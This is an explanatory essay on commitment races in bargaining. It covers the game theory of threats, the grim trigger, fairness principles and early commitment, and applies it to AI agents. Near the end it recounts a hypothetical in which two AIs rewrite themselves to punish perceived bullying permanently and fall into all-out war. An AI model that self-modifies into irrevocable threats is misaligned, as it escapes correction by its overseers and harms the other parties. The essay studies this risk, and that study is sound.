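# Commitment races between AI agents, and how slightly different fairness principles can lead to mutual punishment

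## Bargaining, binding commitments and the grim trigger

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself to a bargaining policy before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. For example, two agents might each resolve to leave others alone and to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet, each makes a request that it considers fair but the other considers bullying, so they punish each other forever.

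The agents could be people, firms, states or AI systems. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that two companies might train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without settling which norms the systems should follow. Most of the ideas needed to understand the problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and most of them are decades old.

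### Dividing a pie

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, such as two trading nations, or an employer and a union. If there were only one way to cooperate, they would have nothing to haggle over. A bargaining problem is therefore a situation with several mutually beneficial agreements, over which the parties have conflicting preferences.

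Suppose Ana and Ben can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. The payoffs without an agreement, here (0, 0), are the disagreement point. If Ana had a standing offer of $2 from somebody else, the disagreement point would be (2, 0), and she would turn down anything less than $2. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where neither can do better without the other doing worse, which here means every split of the full $10. A deal that gives each of them $4 lies inside the frontier, because they could share the remaining $2 and both have more.

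Theorists usually measure the payoffs in utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, scaled so that a 50% chance of something good is worth half as much as having it for certain. Ana and Ben can also agree to toss a coin between two deals, and Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, uses this to justify treating every point on the line between two feasible outcomes as feasible. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This matters because some ideas of fairness depend on the choice of unit and others don't.

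### Two ways to fail

In the Nash demand game, Ana and Ben each demand a share of a pie without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Say Ana demands $7 and Ben $3. Ana would get nothing if she asked for more and slightly less if she asked for slightly less, and the same goes for Ben. Game theorists call such a pair of choices, where nobody gains by changing alone, a Nash equilibrium. But $5 and $5 is also an equilibrium, and so is every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10. Even demanding the full $10 each is an equilibrium, because both get nothing and neither can do better by changing alone. A small error can also lose the players everything. If Ana demands $5.10 and Ben $5, they exceed the total by only ten cents, but both get nothing.

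Chicken has a similar structure with a worse disaster in it. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. In this version Ana's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ana drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver's best outcome is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is a crash. With these payoffs, going straight is the better choice for Ana only if she is more than 90% sure that Ben will swerve. Each driver's best choice therefore depends on what they believe the other will do, so each has a reason to try to influence what the other believes.

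### Commitments, threats and warnings

The well-known way to do that is to tear out the steering wheel and throw it out of the window. Once Ben sees that Ana has done this, he must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so he swerves.

Ana has made a commitment, which means she has bound herself to follow a policy even if doing so later turns out to harm her. She could have done it less drastically, say by signing a contract that fines her heavily for swerving. The commitment helps her only if it is credible, meaning that Ben can see or verify it and therefore believes it. If Ben is wearing a blindfold, Ana has lost the ability to swerve without influencing what he does. Bargaining can turn into a race because there is an advantage to making a credible commitment first.

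What a conditional commitment requires depends on what another agent does or has committed to. Several US states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. A resolve to punish bullies is also conditional. It takes effect only when somebody bullies, and the agent who made it decides what counts as bullying.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two kinds of statement of the form "I shall do X unless you do Y". It is a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A supplier who says "pay more or I'll sell to your rival" is giving a warning if selling to the rival would be just as profitable. A supplier who says "pay more or I'll burn the stock" is making a threat. Warnings are easy to believe because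 the speaker loses nothing by acting on them, whereas threats need a commitment behind them. Since punishing a bully generally leaves the punisher worse off too, a resolve to punish bullies is a threat in this sense, even when the motive is defensive.

Parfit imagined people who are transparent, so that nobody can deceive anybody, and who never knowingly act against their own interests. He argued that a person in this world would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats even at a loss, because everyone would believe the threats. The threat-fulfiller might intend to use them only in self-defence, but would be tempted to go further, for instance by refusing to cooperate without the largest share of the proceeds. The defence against such people is to become, just as transparently, a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. Threatening a known threat-ignorer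 is pointless, because the threatener would only have to carry out the threat at a loss.

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone disposed to carry out threats, and so is able to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone disposed to ignore them. One day the first islander forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island unless the second hands over a coconut. The second refuses, and the first sets off the bomb. Parfit held that it was rational for the second islander to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it over the coconut. Some decision theorists would dispute that verdict, but it is harder to dispute that two dispositions that each made sense to adopt together destroyed both islanders. The explosion happened only because the first islander forgot about the change,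 whereas two agents that punish bullying can end up destroying each other just because they disagree about which demands are bullying.

### The grim trigger

How can a resolve to punish do any good, then? The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played over and over. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* has two firms that can bid high, which amounts to cooperating, or undercut each other with a low bid, which amounts to defecting. With Ana and Ben in their place, the payoffs in each round are:

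| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this if both play the grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first violation and then punishes for ever, here by defecting in every later round. Whether it works depends on how much the players care about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. (One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round.) A player who keeps cooperating gets

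3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a player gains in the round when they first defect. The denominator is the gap between the tempting payoff and the punishment payoff, so a harsher punishment lets less patient players cooperate. The punishment is also credible without a binding commitment, because if Ana will defect for ever, Ben's best reply is to defect as well.

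With δ = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 to each player and defecting is worth only 14, so neither player defects and neither has to carry out the punishment, which is the strategy's appeal. But if the trigger goes off anyway, the punishment is permanent, and each player's future is worth 10 instead of 30. According to Surf Wiki's *Grim trigger*, the strategy does poorly in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and worse still when the players' signals contain errors.

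Players can set off the trigger by accident if they misread a move or disagree about what counts as a violation. Such disagreement can't arise in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, because one of the two moves is labeled "defect" and both players know which. Demands for shares of a pie have no such labels, so Ana and Ben may judge them by different standards. They can then fall into mutual grim-triggering, in which each permanently punishes the other for what looks like a violation.

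### Too many stable outcomes

The main result in this area of game theory suggests that more than one way of sharing the gains can be stable, and that stability alone therefore doesn't determine the labels.

If Ana cooperates in every round of the same Prisoner's Dilemma while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting, Ben averages 4 per round and Ana averages 1.5. Ana does worse than if both always cooperated, but better than the 1 per round she would get if both always defected. So if Ben will respond to any resistance by defecting forever, Ana does best to accept the arrangement, provided she is patient enough (with these payoffs, a discount factor above about 0.84). The reverse arrangement, in which Ana alternates and Ben always cooperates, is equally stable.

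The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If two players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game can deliver any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. (With more players, the result needs a further technical condition.) Almost any arrangement that is better for each player than being on their own can therefore last, as long as everyone expects departures to be punished. Lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, give a simpler version that shows how this works. The players keep to an outcome they all prefer to some equilibrium of the one-round game, and if anyone deviates,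 they play that equilibrium forever. This strategy is called the grim trigger, and it can sustain unequal outcomes as readily as equal ones.

So something outside the theorem has to select an arrangement. Stastny and colleagues call this a norm. It consists of complying behaviour, punishing behaviour, and a rule for judging whether an agent has deviated. Two agents can agree that deviations deserve punishment and still disagree about how to identify them.

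### Four principles of fairness

A natural source for such a rule is a fairness principle, which picks one outcome on the Pareto frontier as the fair one. In a symmetric situation, where swapping the players changes nothing, a fair coin toss between Ana's favourite outcome and Ben's satisfies any impartial principle. The choice is harder when the players' positions differ.

Stastny and colleagues use a small game to show this. Ana and Ben want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, Ana gets 4 and Ben gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they end up at different concerts they get nothing. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two payoffs, d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement payoffs (zero here), and e₁ and e₂ for the most that each player could possibly get, which is 4 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Four well-known principles then come out as follows:

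| Principle | Rule for choosing on the Pareto frontier | Choice in the concert game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) | Toss a fair coin: 3 and 1.5 on average |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Set (x₁ − d₁)/(e₁ − d₁) equal to (x₂ − d₂)/(e₂ − d₂) | Toss a fair coin: 3 and 1.5 on average |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂ | Stravinsky: 2 and 2 |
| Utilitarian | Maximise x₁ + x₂ | Bach: 4 and 1 |

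The coin toss is best under the Nash principle because the product of the players' payoffs is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 if they choose either concert for certain. It is also best under the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle because it gives each player three quarters of the most that player could get.

Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences. Bach is then worth 4 to the other player and 10 to Ben, and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 20. The utilitarian principle switches from Bach to Stravinsky, and the egalitarian principle switches from Stravinsky to Bach. Without a meaningful way to compare one person's utility with another's, these two principles give answers that depend on the units. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles still recommend the coin flip.

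Those two both satisfy Pareto optimality (leave no joint gain unrealized), symmetry (treat symmetric positions alike) and this indifference to units. They differ on one further axiom.

Nash assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if some options disappear but the agreed outcome is still available, the agreement should stay the same. He argued that two people who think a deal is fair among many options should be willing to promise not to consider some of the others. His proof also uses this axiom. He chooses units so that the outcome with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). Every feasible outcome then lies inside the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, since any feasible outcome beyond it could be mixed with (1, 1) to get a product above 1. The triangle is symmetric, so (1, 1) is the only point in it that satisfies both symmetry and Pareto optimality. By independence, (1,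 1) is still the solution when the infeasible parts of the triangle are removed.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence, one of Nash's four axioms, with monotonicity and reached a different unique solution. Rachmilevitch states monotonicity precisely in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. Suppose the options expand so that Ana's best possible payoff stays the same and, for every payoff Ana might get, the most Ben can get does not fall. Then Ben should not end up worse off.

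The Nash principle can break this rule. If the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), the principle picks (75, 75). If the options then improve so that the frontier runs from (0, 100) to (100, 70) and then straight down, the principle picks (100, 70), and Ben loses 5 because his options got better. The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle would raise both players from 75 to about 77.

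The Kalai-Smorodinsky principle can also shrink someone's fair share when they lose options they would never have received. Suppose a new rule forbids Ben to take more than half of a pie that he and Ana value equally. The Nash principle still selects the even split, which the rule allows. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, Ben's fair share shrinks because the most he could hope for has halved. Repealing the rule would then hurt Ana, so the principle fails the stronger demand that expanding the options should never hurt anyone, although Stastny and colleagues list it as passing.

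No principle can have all of these properties. Rachmilevitch notes that, given the three shared axioms, only Nash's principle satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. In a survey of the field, Kibris (2008) points out that an axiom need not be desirable in every real negotiation. Which axiom to give up may therefore depend on the case. Even agents who reason carefully could disagree about which fairness principle should select the agreement, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

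Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two views of a fair split lead to different outcomes, each side will pick the one that favours it. He had faced such a conflict himself when negotiating with a partner 2,000 times the size of his own side. The partner could buy ingredients so much more cheaply that a deal might save $5 million, and the two sides had to agree on how to split the savings.

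## Why agents gain by committing before they know each other

If each side will argue for the view of fairness that favours it, an agent can avoid the argument by committing to its own view before the two sides meet. The other side must then accept that view or go without a deal, unless it has also committed. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay on the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a certain kind of agent wants to make commitments as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster for everyone. He was not certain that this is a big problem, but he thought the stakes so high that solving bargaining might matter more than giving AI systems the right values.

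### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than the one philosophers use. These agents choose actions entirely on the basis of the expected consequences, and they don't care how they came to face the options in front of them. If a robber has arranged things so that Ana's best remaining option is to hand over her money, she hands it over, and the fact that the robber arranged it gives her no reason to refuse. Kokotajlo deliberately rules out looser definitions on which obeying the moral law can itself be a consequence, because then everyone would be a consequentialist. Somebody who refuses blackmail on principle, even at a loss, doesn't count as one. (He admits that the definition is fuzzy.)

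He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to the incentives other agents set up, so they give in to credible threats. Both traits come from considering only whether an action would benefit them, whether Ana is deciding to make a threat or Ben is deciding to resist it.

Reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist child won't give lunch money to a bully if doing so would invite more bullying later. But reputation fails to protect an agent when the present stakes are large compared with future ones, or when nobody else is watching. It can also fail in a long relationship, as when Ana accepted the lopsided arrangement in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because she expected Ben to defect forever if she resisted. If Ben can commit to that response before Ana commits to anything,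 he can choose the arrangement that suits him.

Among consequentialists, an agent that commits early can largely control what a later one does. Each therefore wants to commit early, but an agent that does so knows less about the world, game theory and whom it will meet. To the objection that a clever agent would see this danger and choose a better commitment, Kokotajlo replies that an agent wants to think longer before doing anything drastic, but also wants to influence others who may be learning about it. The second motive pushes it to commit sooner than would otherwise be wise, so it may commit before it is clever enough to see the danger.

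He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to grab the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Both would gain if they kept passing, but each wants to grab just before the other does, so in the standard analysis the first player grabs at once. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, although toddlers can't make such threats binding.

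### A timing game

A small game shows how much agents can lose this way. Ana and Ben have a pie of 10 to share. Without knowing the other's choice, each must either commit now to taking 8 or wait. If only one commits, the other gives in and takes 2. If both commit, their demands total 16, so both get nothing. If both wait, they split the pie evenly.

| | Ben commits | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana commits** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
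| **Ana waits** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Ana should commit if she expects Ben to wait, since she gets 8 instead of 5, and wait if she expects him to commit, since she gets 2 instead of 0. There are two equilibria in which one commits and the other waits, but the game gives Ana and Ben no basis for choosing between them. They can't find out by observing each other either, because an agent that commits early has to do so before it observes the other.

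There is one equilibrium that treats them alike. In it, each commits with the same probability p, chosen so that the other does equally well either way:

8(1 − p) = 2p + 5(1 − p), so p = 3/5.

Each agent commits with probability 0.6, so both commit with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Each agent's expected payoff is 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, but each would get 5 if both waited. Their combined expected loss of 3.6 equals the whole pie of 10 multiplied by the probability of conflict.

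The result gets worse as the lone committer's share grows. If that share is s and the other player gets 10 − s, the same calculation gives p = (s − 5)/5.

| Lone committer's share | Chance that each commits | Chance of conflict | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A more destructive conflict has the opposite effect. If two committers each lose 10 instead of getting nothing, and a lone committer gets 8, each agent commits only a fifth of the time. The probability of conflict is then 4%, and each agent expects 4.4. So one might hope that agents would be careful enough to avoid a terrible war.

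But this relies on each of them knowing how likely the other is to commit, and agents that commit before learning about each other are likely to get this wrong. In the original game, anyone who puts the chance that the other commits below 60% should commit for certain. If Ana and Ben each put it at 50%, each expects 4 from committing and 3.5 from waiting, so both commit and both get nothing. With the more destructive conflict, both also commit if each puts the chance at 10%, and each loses 10.

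### Letters that cross in the post

Most of this logic is much older than the worry about AI. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer's power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind himself. He described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Just saying that he won't go higher is not very convincing. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

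In practice such a bet may not hold, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. To set such difficulties aside, Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everybody knows it. There, if each side knows what the other would accept, each tries to make the first firm offer, and the other side takes it.

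Then he made the two sides bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer when signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. While Ana's letter is in the post, Ben may sign his own, leaving them bound to incompatible positions with no sale. This is another form of the timing game, in which the postal delay keeps each side from knowing that the other has committed.

AI systems might come closer to this imaginary culture than people do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, suggests in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that an AI could make itself credible by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. It thinks this could create new ways to cooperate, but could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

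Schelling also noticed that a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle. A union can hardly persuade an employer that it will never accept less than $2.07½ an hour, because nothing distinguishes that number from $2.02¼. It can instead commit to "profit sharing" or "cost-of-living increases" and derive the number from that principle. An agent can use a principle of fairness in the same way, and may then bind itself to the principle long before it knows what number will result.

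### Commitments that might not hold

Commitments sometimes fail, as when a minister swears never to back down and then does. The possibility of failure might make conflict rarer, since deadlocked parties can still retreat, but economists who modelled it found that it can also make reckless demands more attractive.

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates and extends it. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player can hold firm or accept the other's offer, but backing down has a cost that neither knew when making the demand. In the simplest version, the cost is either zero or more than the whole pie, so a player is either free to back down or stuck. Crawford assumed that players learn only their own costs. He found that disagreement can occur,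 and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when the chance of getting stuck is small.

A calculation helps explain why even weak commitments guarantee a risk of conflict. The calculation is simplest in Dutta's variant, where both costs become public after the players make their demands. Suppose each player gets stuck with probability 0.25, and both plan to demand 5. Ana considers demanding almost 10 instead.

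- With probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 she is stuck and Ben is free, so he gives in and she gains nearly 5.
- With probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 both are stuck, and she loses the 5 she would have had.
- Otherwise she is free to retreat and can still get at least 5.

Ana gains about 0.6 on average, so the peaceful arrangement isn't stable. It is unstable whenever the chance of getting stuck is below one half, because she is then more likely to be stuck alone than at the same time as Ben.

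Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, reached a bleaker conclusion for irrevocable commitments that slightly reduce the payoff of the player who makes them. In the equilibria where neither player randomizes, one of them takes the entire surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they disagree with high probability. This is because a lone committer takes all 10, as the last row of the table above shows, leaving nothing for a player who waits. If committing reduces a player's payoff by 0.1, each player in the symmetric equilibrium commits with probability 0.98, and they conflict about 96% of the time.

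In the two economists' 2008 version, each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability q, independently of the other. If q is below 1 and an attempt lowers a player's payoff by a small enough amount, iterated strict dominance (repeatedly eliminating choices that are worse whatever the opponent does) leaves only one outcome, in which both players try to commit to taking the whole surplus and conflict occurs with probability q². If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain: the first player takes everything, the second player takes everything, or conflict is highly likely.

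A small chance that an attempt to commit will fail removes the outcomes in which one side gives way. Suppose Ben tries to claim all 10, and his attempt holds with probability 0.9. If it holds, Ana gets nothing whatever she does. If it fails, she gets 5 if she waited (assuming an even split when neither is committed), but all 10 if she made her own attempt and it held. Waiting therefore gives her 0.5 on average, while trying gives her 0.95, minus the small cost of the attempt. Ben reasons in the same way, so both try. They end up in conflict with probability 0.81, and each expects less than a fifth of what an even split would give.

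The clash between early commitments depends on what kind of commitment is possible. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the clash may be unavoidable when players can attempt commitments only before negotiations start and cannot be certain of success. Dutta shows that the result also relies on each attempt having the same chance of success regardless of how much the player demands. Suppose instead that the penalty for backing down can take any value in a continuous range, and that both players learn the penalties almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedier demand then leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to hold to its own demand. In that setting, disagreement disappears if both players face the same uncertain penalty. It also disappears if their penalties are independent and tend to be high enough, in which case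 demanding half each is an equilibrium.

At the other extreme, Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both players' power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalized form of the Nash solution. These results help little if an agent can rewrite itself so that it cannot back down, because its opponent then gains nothing by waiting for it to concede.

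The number of parties and the voting rule also affect whether commitment leads to inefficiency. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. A bargain between two agents needs the consent of both, so it falls under the unanimity rule.

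### Early without a clock

In Schelling's story, who is first depends on the post. But Kokotajlo stresses that "first" in a commitment race need not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about others on its own timeline, and whether it is first depends on which commitments it already knows about when it makes its own.

Suppose Ben signs a binding demand in January, after running an accurate simulation of how Ana will behave in June. The simulated Ana demands 8, so Ben demands 2. In June the real Ana demands 8 and gets it. Ben chose five months before Ana, but his choice depended on hers, while she chose without considering him. People who work on these problems would say that Ana was earlier in *logical time*, the order in which facts about decisions feed into other decisions.

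In an ordinary race, Ana could think about Ben for as long as she liked, provided she posted her letter before his arrived. If Ben can predict her, thinking about him becomes risky. She may work out that he will demand 8 whatever she does and, being a coward, settle for 2. Ben can foresee this, which gives him a reason to become an agent that demands 8 whatever she does. If she had decided before thinking about him, he would have had to adapt to her.

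The pressure is strongest in what Kokotajlo calls acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate each reason about what the other would do. He writes that many others may be observing an agent's thoughts, so the agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. He credits the researchers Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with having already described the problem in this setting.

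An agent that thinks less can therefore come out ahead. Schelling had already argued that intelligence isn't always an advantage in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone not intelligent enough to understand it. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* objects that such agents have no power in acausal trade. Either they really are as stupid as rocks, or more intelligent beings built them to be stubborn, in which case others will deal with the builders instead. The objection seems right about agents that really are that stupid, but in the second case the contest is then between the builders. The same essay accepts that everyone in such a race knows the advantage of committing before reading what others have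 committed to.

Natural selection could set up a similar contest without foresight. In a simple example, thieves and victims meet repeatedly. Each theft moves 2 from the victim to the thief, and a victim who punishes it loses 1 to make the thief lose 4. If victims punish every theft by reflex, thieves who learn from experience find that stealing leaves them 2 worse off, and they stop. If thieves steal by reflex, victims who learn from experience find that punishing loses them another 1 without preventing theft, and they stop punishing. Each side therefore does better by acting on reflex while the other is still learning. If both act on reflex, every meeting brings a theft and a punishment, which leaves the thief 2 worse off and the victim 3 worse off.

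### Many commitments at once

An agent could in principle make a separate commitment for every situation it might meet, but becoming updateless achieves the same result more quickly. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs, whatever it learns afterwards, so it behaves as if it had already committed to a response to every threat, offer and opponent it might encounter. Kokotajlo writes that consequentialists have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible.

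In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gets 1 for going straight alone, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. Before Ana knows anything about Ben, she thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a flexible driver who can predict her policy and will respond to it, and a 10% chance that he goes straight no matter what.

If her policy is to swerve whenever she learns that Ben won't, a flexible Ben will commit to going straight, so she gets −1 against either kind of Ben. If her policy is always to go straight, the flexible Ben swerves and the stubborn one crashes into her, which gives her 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 on average. Given her starting beliefs, always going straight is therefore better, and it would be for any probability of a flexible Ben above 9/11, or about 82%.

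Now Ana learns that Ben is stubborn. An ordinary consequentialist would swerve and lose 1, but an updateless Ana drives on and loses 10, because driving on is still the better policy according to her earlier beliefs. If Ben is also updateless and started with similar beliefs about Ana, then both drive on because each initially thought the other was unlikely to be stubborn.

Updateless agents are also subject to commitment races. If Ana had started out 90% sure that Ben was stubborn, her best policy would have been to swerve, and she would have kept giving way to him for good. Her beliefs when she stops updating determine whom she will bully and whom she will obey, so she has a reason to stop before she learns anything discouraging.

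Being updateless may not free Ana from the need to commit early. An updateless agent can wait until a situation arises and then work out what it *would* have committed to earlier, but it has to decide which parts of its present knowledge to leave out of the calculation. If Ana includes her knowledge that opponents like Ben are common, she'll conclude that she would have committed to giving in. If she leaves out too much, she'll follow a plan based on very little understanding. It isn't obvious where to draw the line, and the choice affects how she fares against everyone she meets.

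Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

### Refusing to look

It seems that either side could end the race by refusing to find out what the other has committed to, because a consequentialist gives in only to commitments it knows about. If Ben wears a blindfold, Ana gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel, and if both wear one, neither has any reason to throw away the wheel.

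Schelling partly agreed. In his example of bargaining by letter, the side that can't receive messages may have the advantage, because no message can deter it from making its own commitment. But the other side must know this, and it's too late to become unreachable once the other side has committed to a threat.

*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) tested this condition with 254 participants in Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, player A demanded part of 100 points, then player B made a demand, and both got nothing if the total exceeded 100. In one version, B first decided whether to see A's demand, and A was told B's decision. If B chose to look, A could demand nearly everything, knowing that B would do best to take what was left. If B refused, they were in effect demanding at the same time, and the natural prediction was 50 each, so B should refuse. In other versions, A never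 found out whether B was looking, so refusing couldn't influence A, and B should look.

Participants learned to do what the theory predicted in each case, but they took considerably longer to learn to refuse information. Poulsen suggests that people arrive believing that information is good, which is usually true but loses them points here.

So a blindfold works as a commitment. It binds Ben to act on his guess about Ana instead of on what she does, and it can influence her only if she learns of it before she commits herself. Ana and Ben may now race to be the first seen wearing one. If Ben puts his on without Ana noticing, she may still throw away her steering wheel, and he may drive into her. A blindfold protects even less when agents learn about each other by simulation. Ben can decline to simulate Ana, but that doesn't stop her from simulating him, predicting that he'll rely on his guess,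 and adapting to it. He then gets the advantage of having moved early, but also the risk of having guessed wrong.

### Keeping options open

Another reason to doubt the argument is that an agent that can't take back a commitment gives up every better plan it might have thought of later. It should therefore be far more hesitant than a person, who can usually break an oath and put up with the embarrassment. Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with this hesitation. It requires only that each agent commits sooner than would be best for all of them, not that it commits at the first possible moment. Agents commit too soon because the one that commits gets the advantage while both share the risk of a clash.

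*Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2024) models this trade-off with two political factions that dislike the status quo but want different reforms. A reform needs the consent of both. A "hard" faction would rather keep the status quo than accept the other's reform, while a "soft" faction would accept it. Neither faction knows whether the other is hard or soft. Chances to play hardball arrive at random, and a faction that takes one forces its opponent to choose permanently between that faction's reform and the status quo.

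Hard factions move at their first chance. Soft factions wait at first, because each day without a move from the other side makes it more likely that the other side is soft too. But they don't wait forever, since a soft opponent is making the same calculation and might move first. A soft faction may therefore move just before a hard opponent would have. The hard opponent then refuses, and the status quo stays, even though the soft faction would have accepted the opponent's reform.

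Suppose a hard faction gets a chance to move once a month on average and a soft one once every three months, and each can learn the other's type only by watching. Suppose also that a soft faction would gain half as much from replacing the other's reform with its own as from replacing the status quo with the other's reform. Yao's formulas then imply that if soft factions took their first chance, one facing a hard opponent would cause an avoidable deadlock 25% of the time. A soft faction that starts out 80% sure its opponent is hard waits about two and a half months before it is willing to move, which cuts that figure to about 2%. One that starts out only 20% sure doesn't wait at all.

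Optimism about the other side therefore makes avoidable deadlock more likely. Allowing for how often the opponent really is hard, the confident soft faction ends up in such a deadlock about 5% of the time and the worried one less than 2%. Yao gives an example from the US Congress in 2017. Republican leaders expected their party's Freedom Caucus to vote for a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act, but the caucus wanted a more radical bill and withheld its votes, and the law stayed in place.

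More surprisingly, the factions do better when news that a soft faction is willing to compromise is more likely to leak. The absence of a leak is then weaker evidence about whether the opponent is hard or soft, so soft factions take longer to become confident and make fewer mistakes. Factions can therefore remain patient despite the incentive to pre-empt, but how patient they are depends on what each side initially believes about the other. Those beliefs are accurate in Yao's model, but they may not be when agents commit before they know much about each other.

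People don't always use commitment power as ruthlessly as the argument assumes. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide €12. One proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could make a binding commitment beforehand, a purely selfish responder should have insisted on €10, but most insisted on about half or a little more. When both could commit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, both tended to commit to the even split.

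In the later rounds of both versions, participants lost almost no money, whereas proposers and responders without commitments kept losing some to rejected offers. The researchers think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best, and a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would have neither motive. The even split was also easy to find, which must have helped. If half of the participants had committed to the Nash solution and the other half to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in a game where the two differ, they could have made incompatible demands despite equally decent intentions.

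## How two slightly different fairness principles produce permanent punishment

In Kokotajlo's main example of a disastrous commitment race, from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs think about game theory for a little while and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up in all-out war, although neither set out to exploit anybody.

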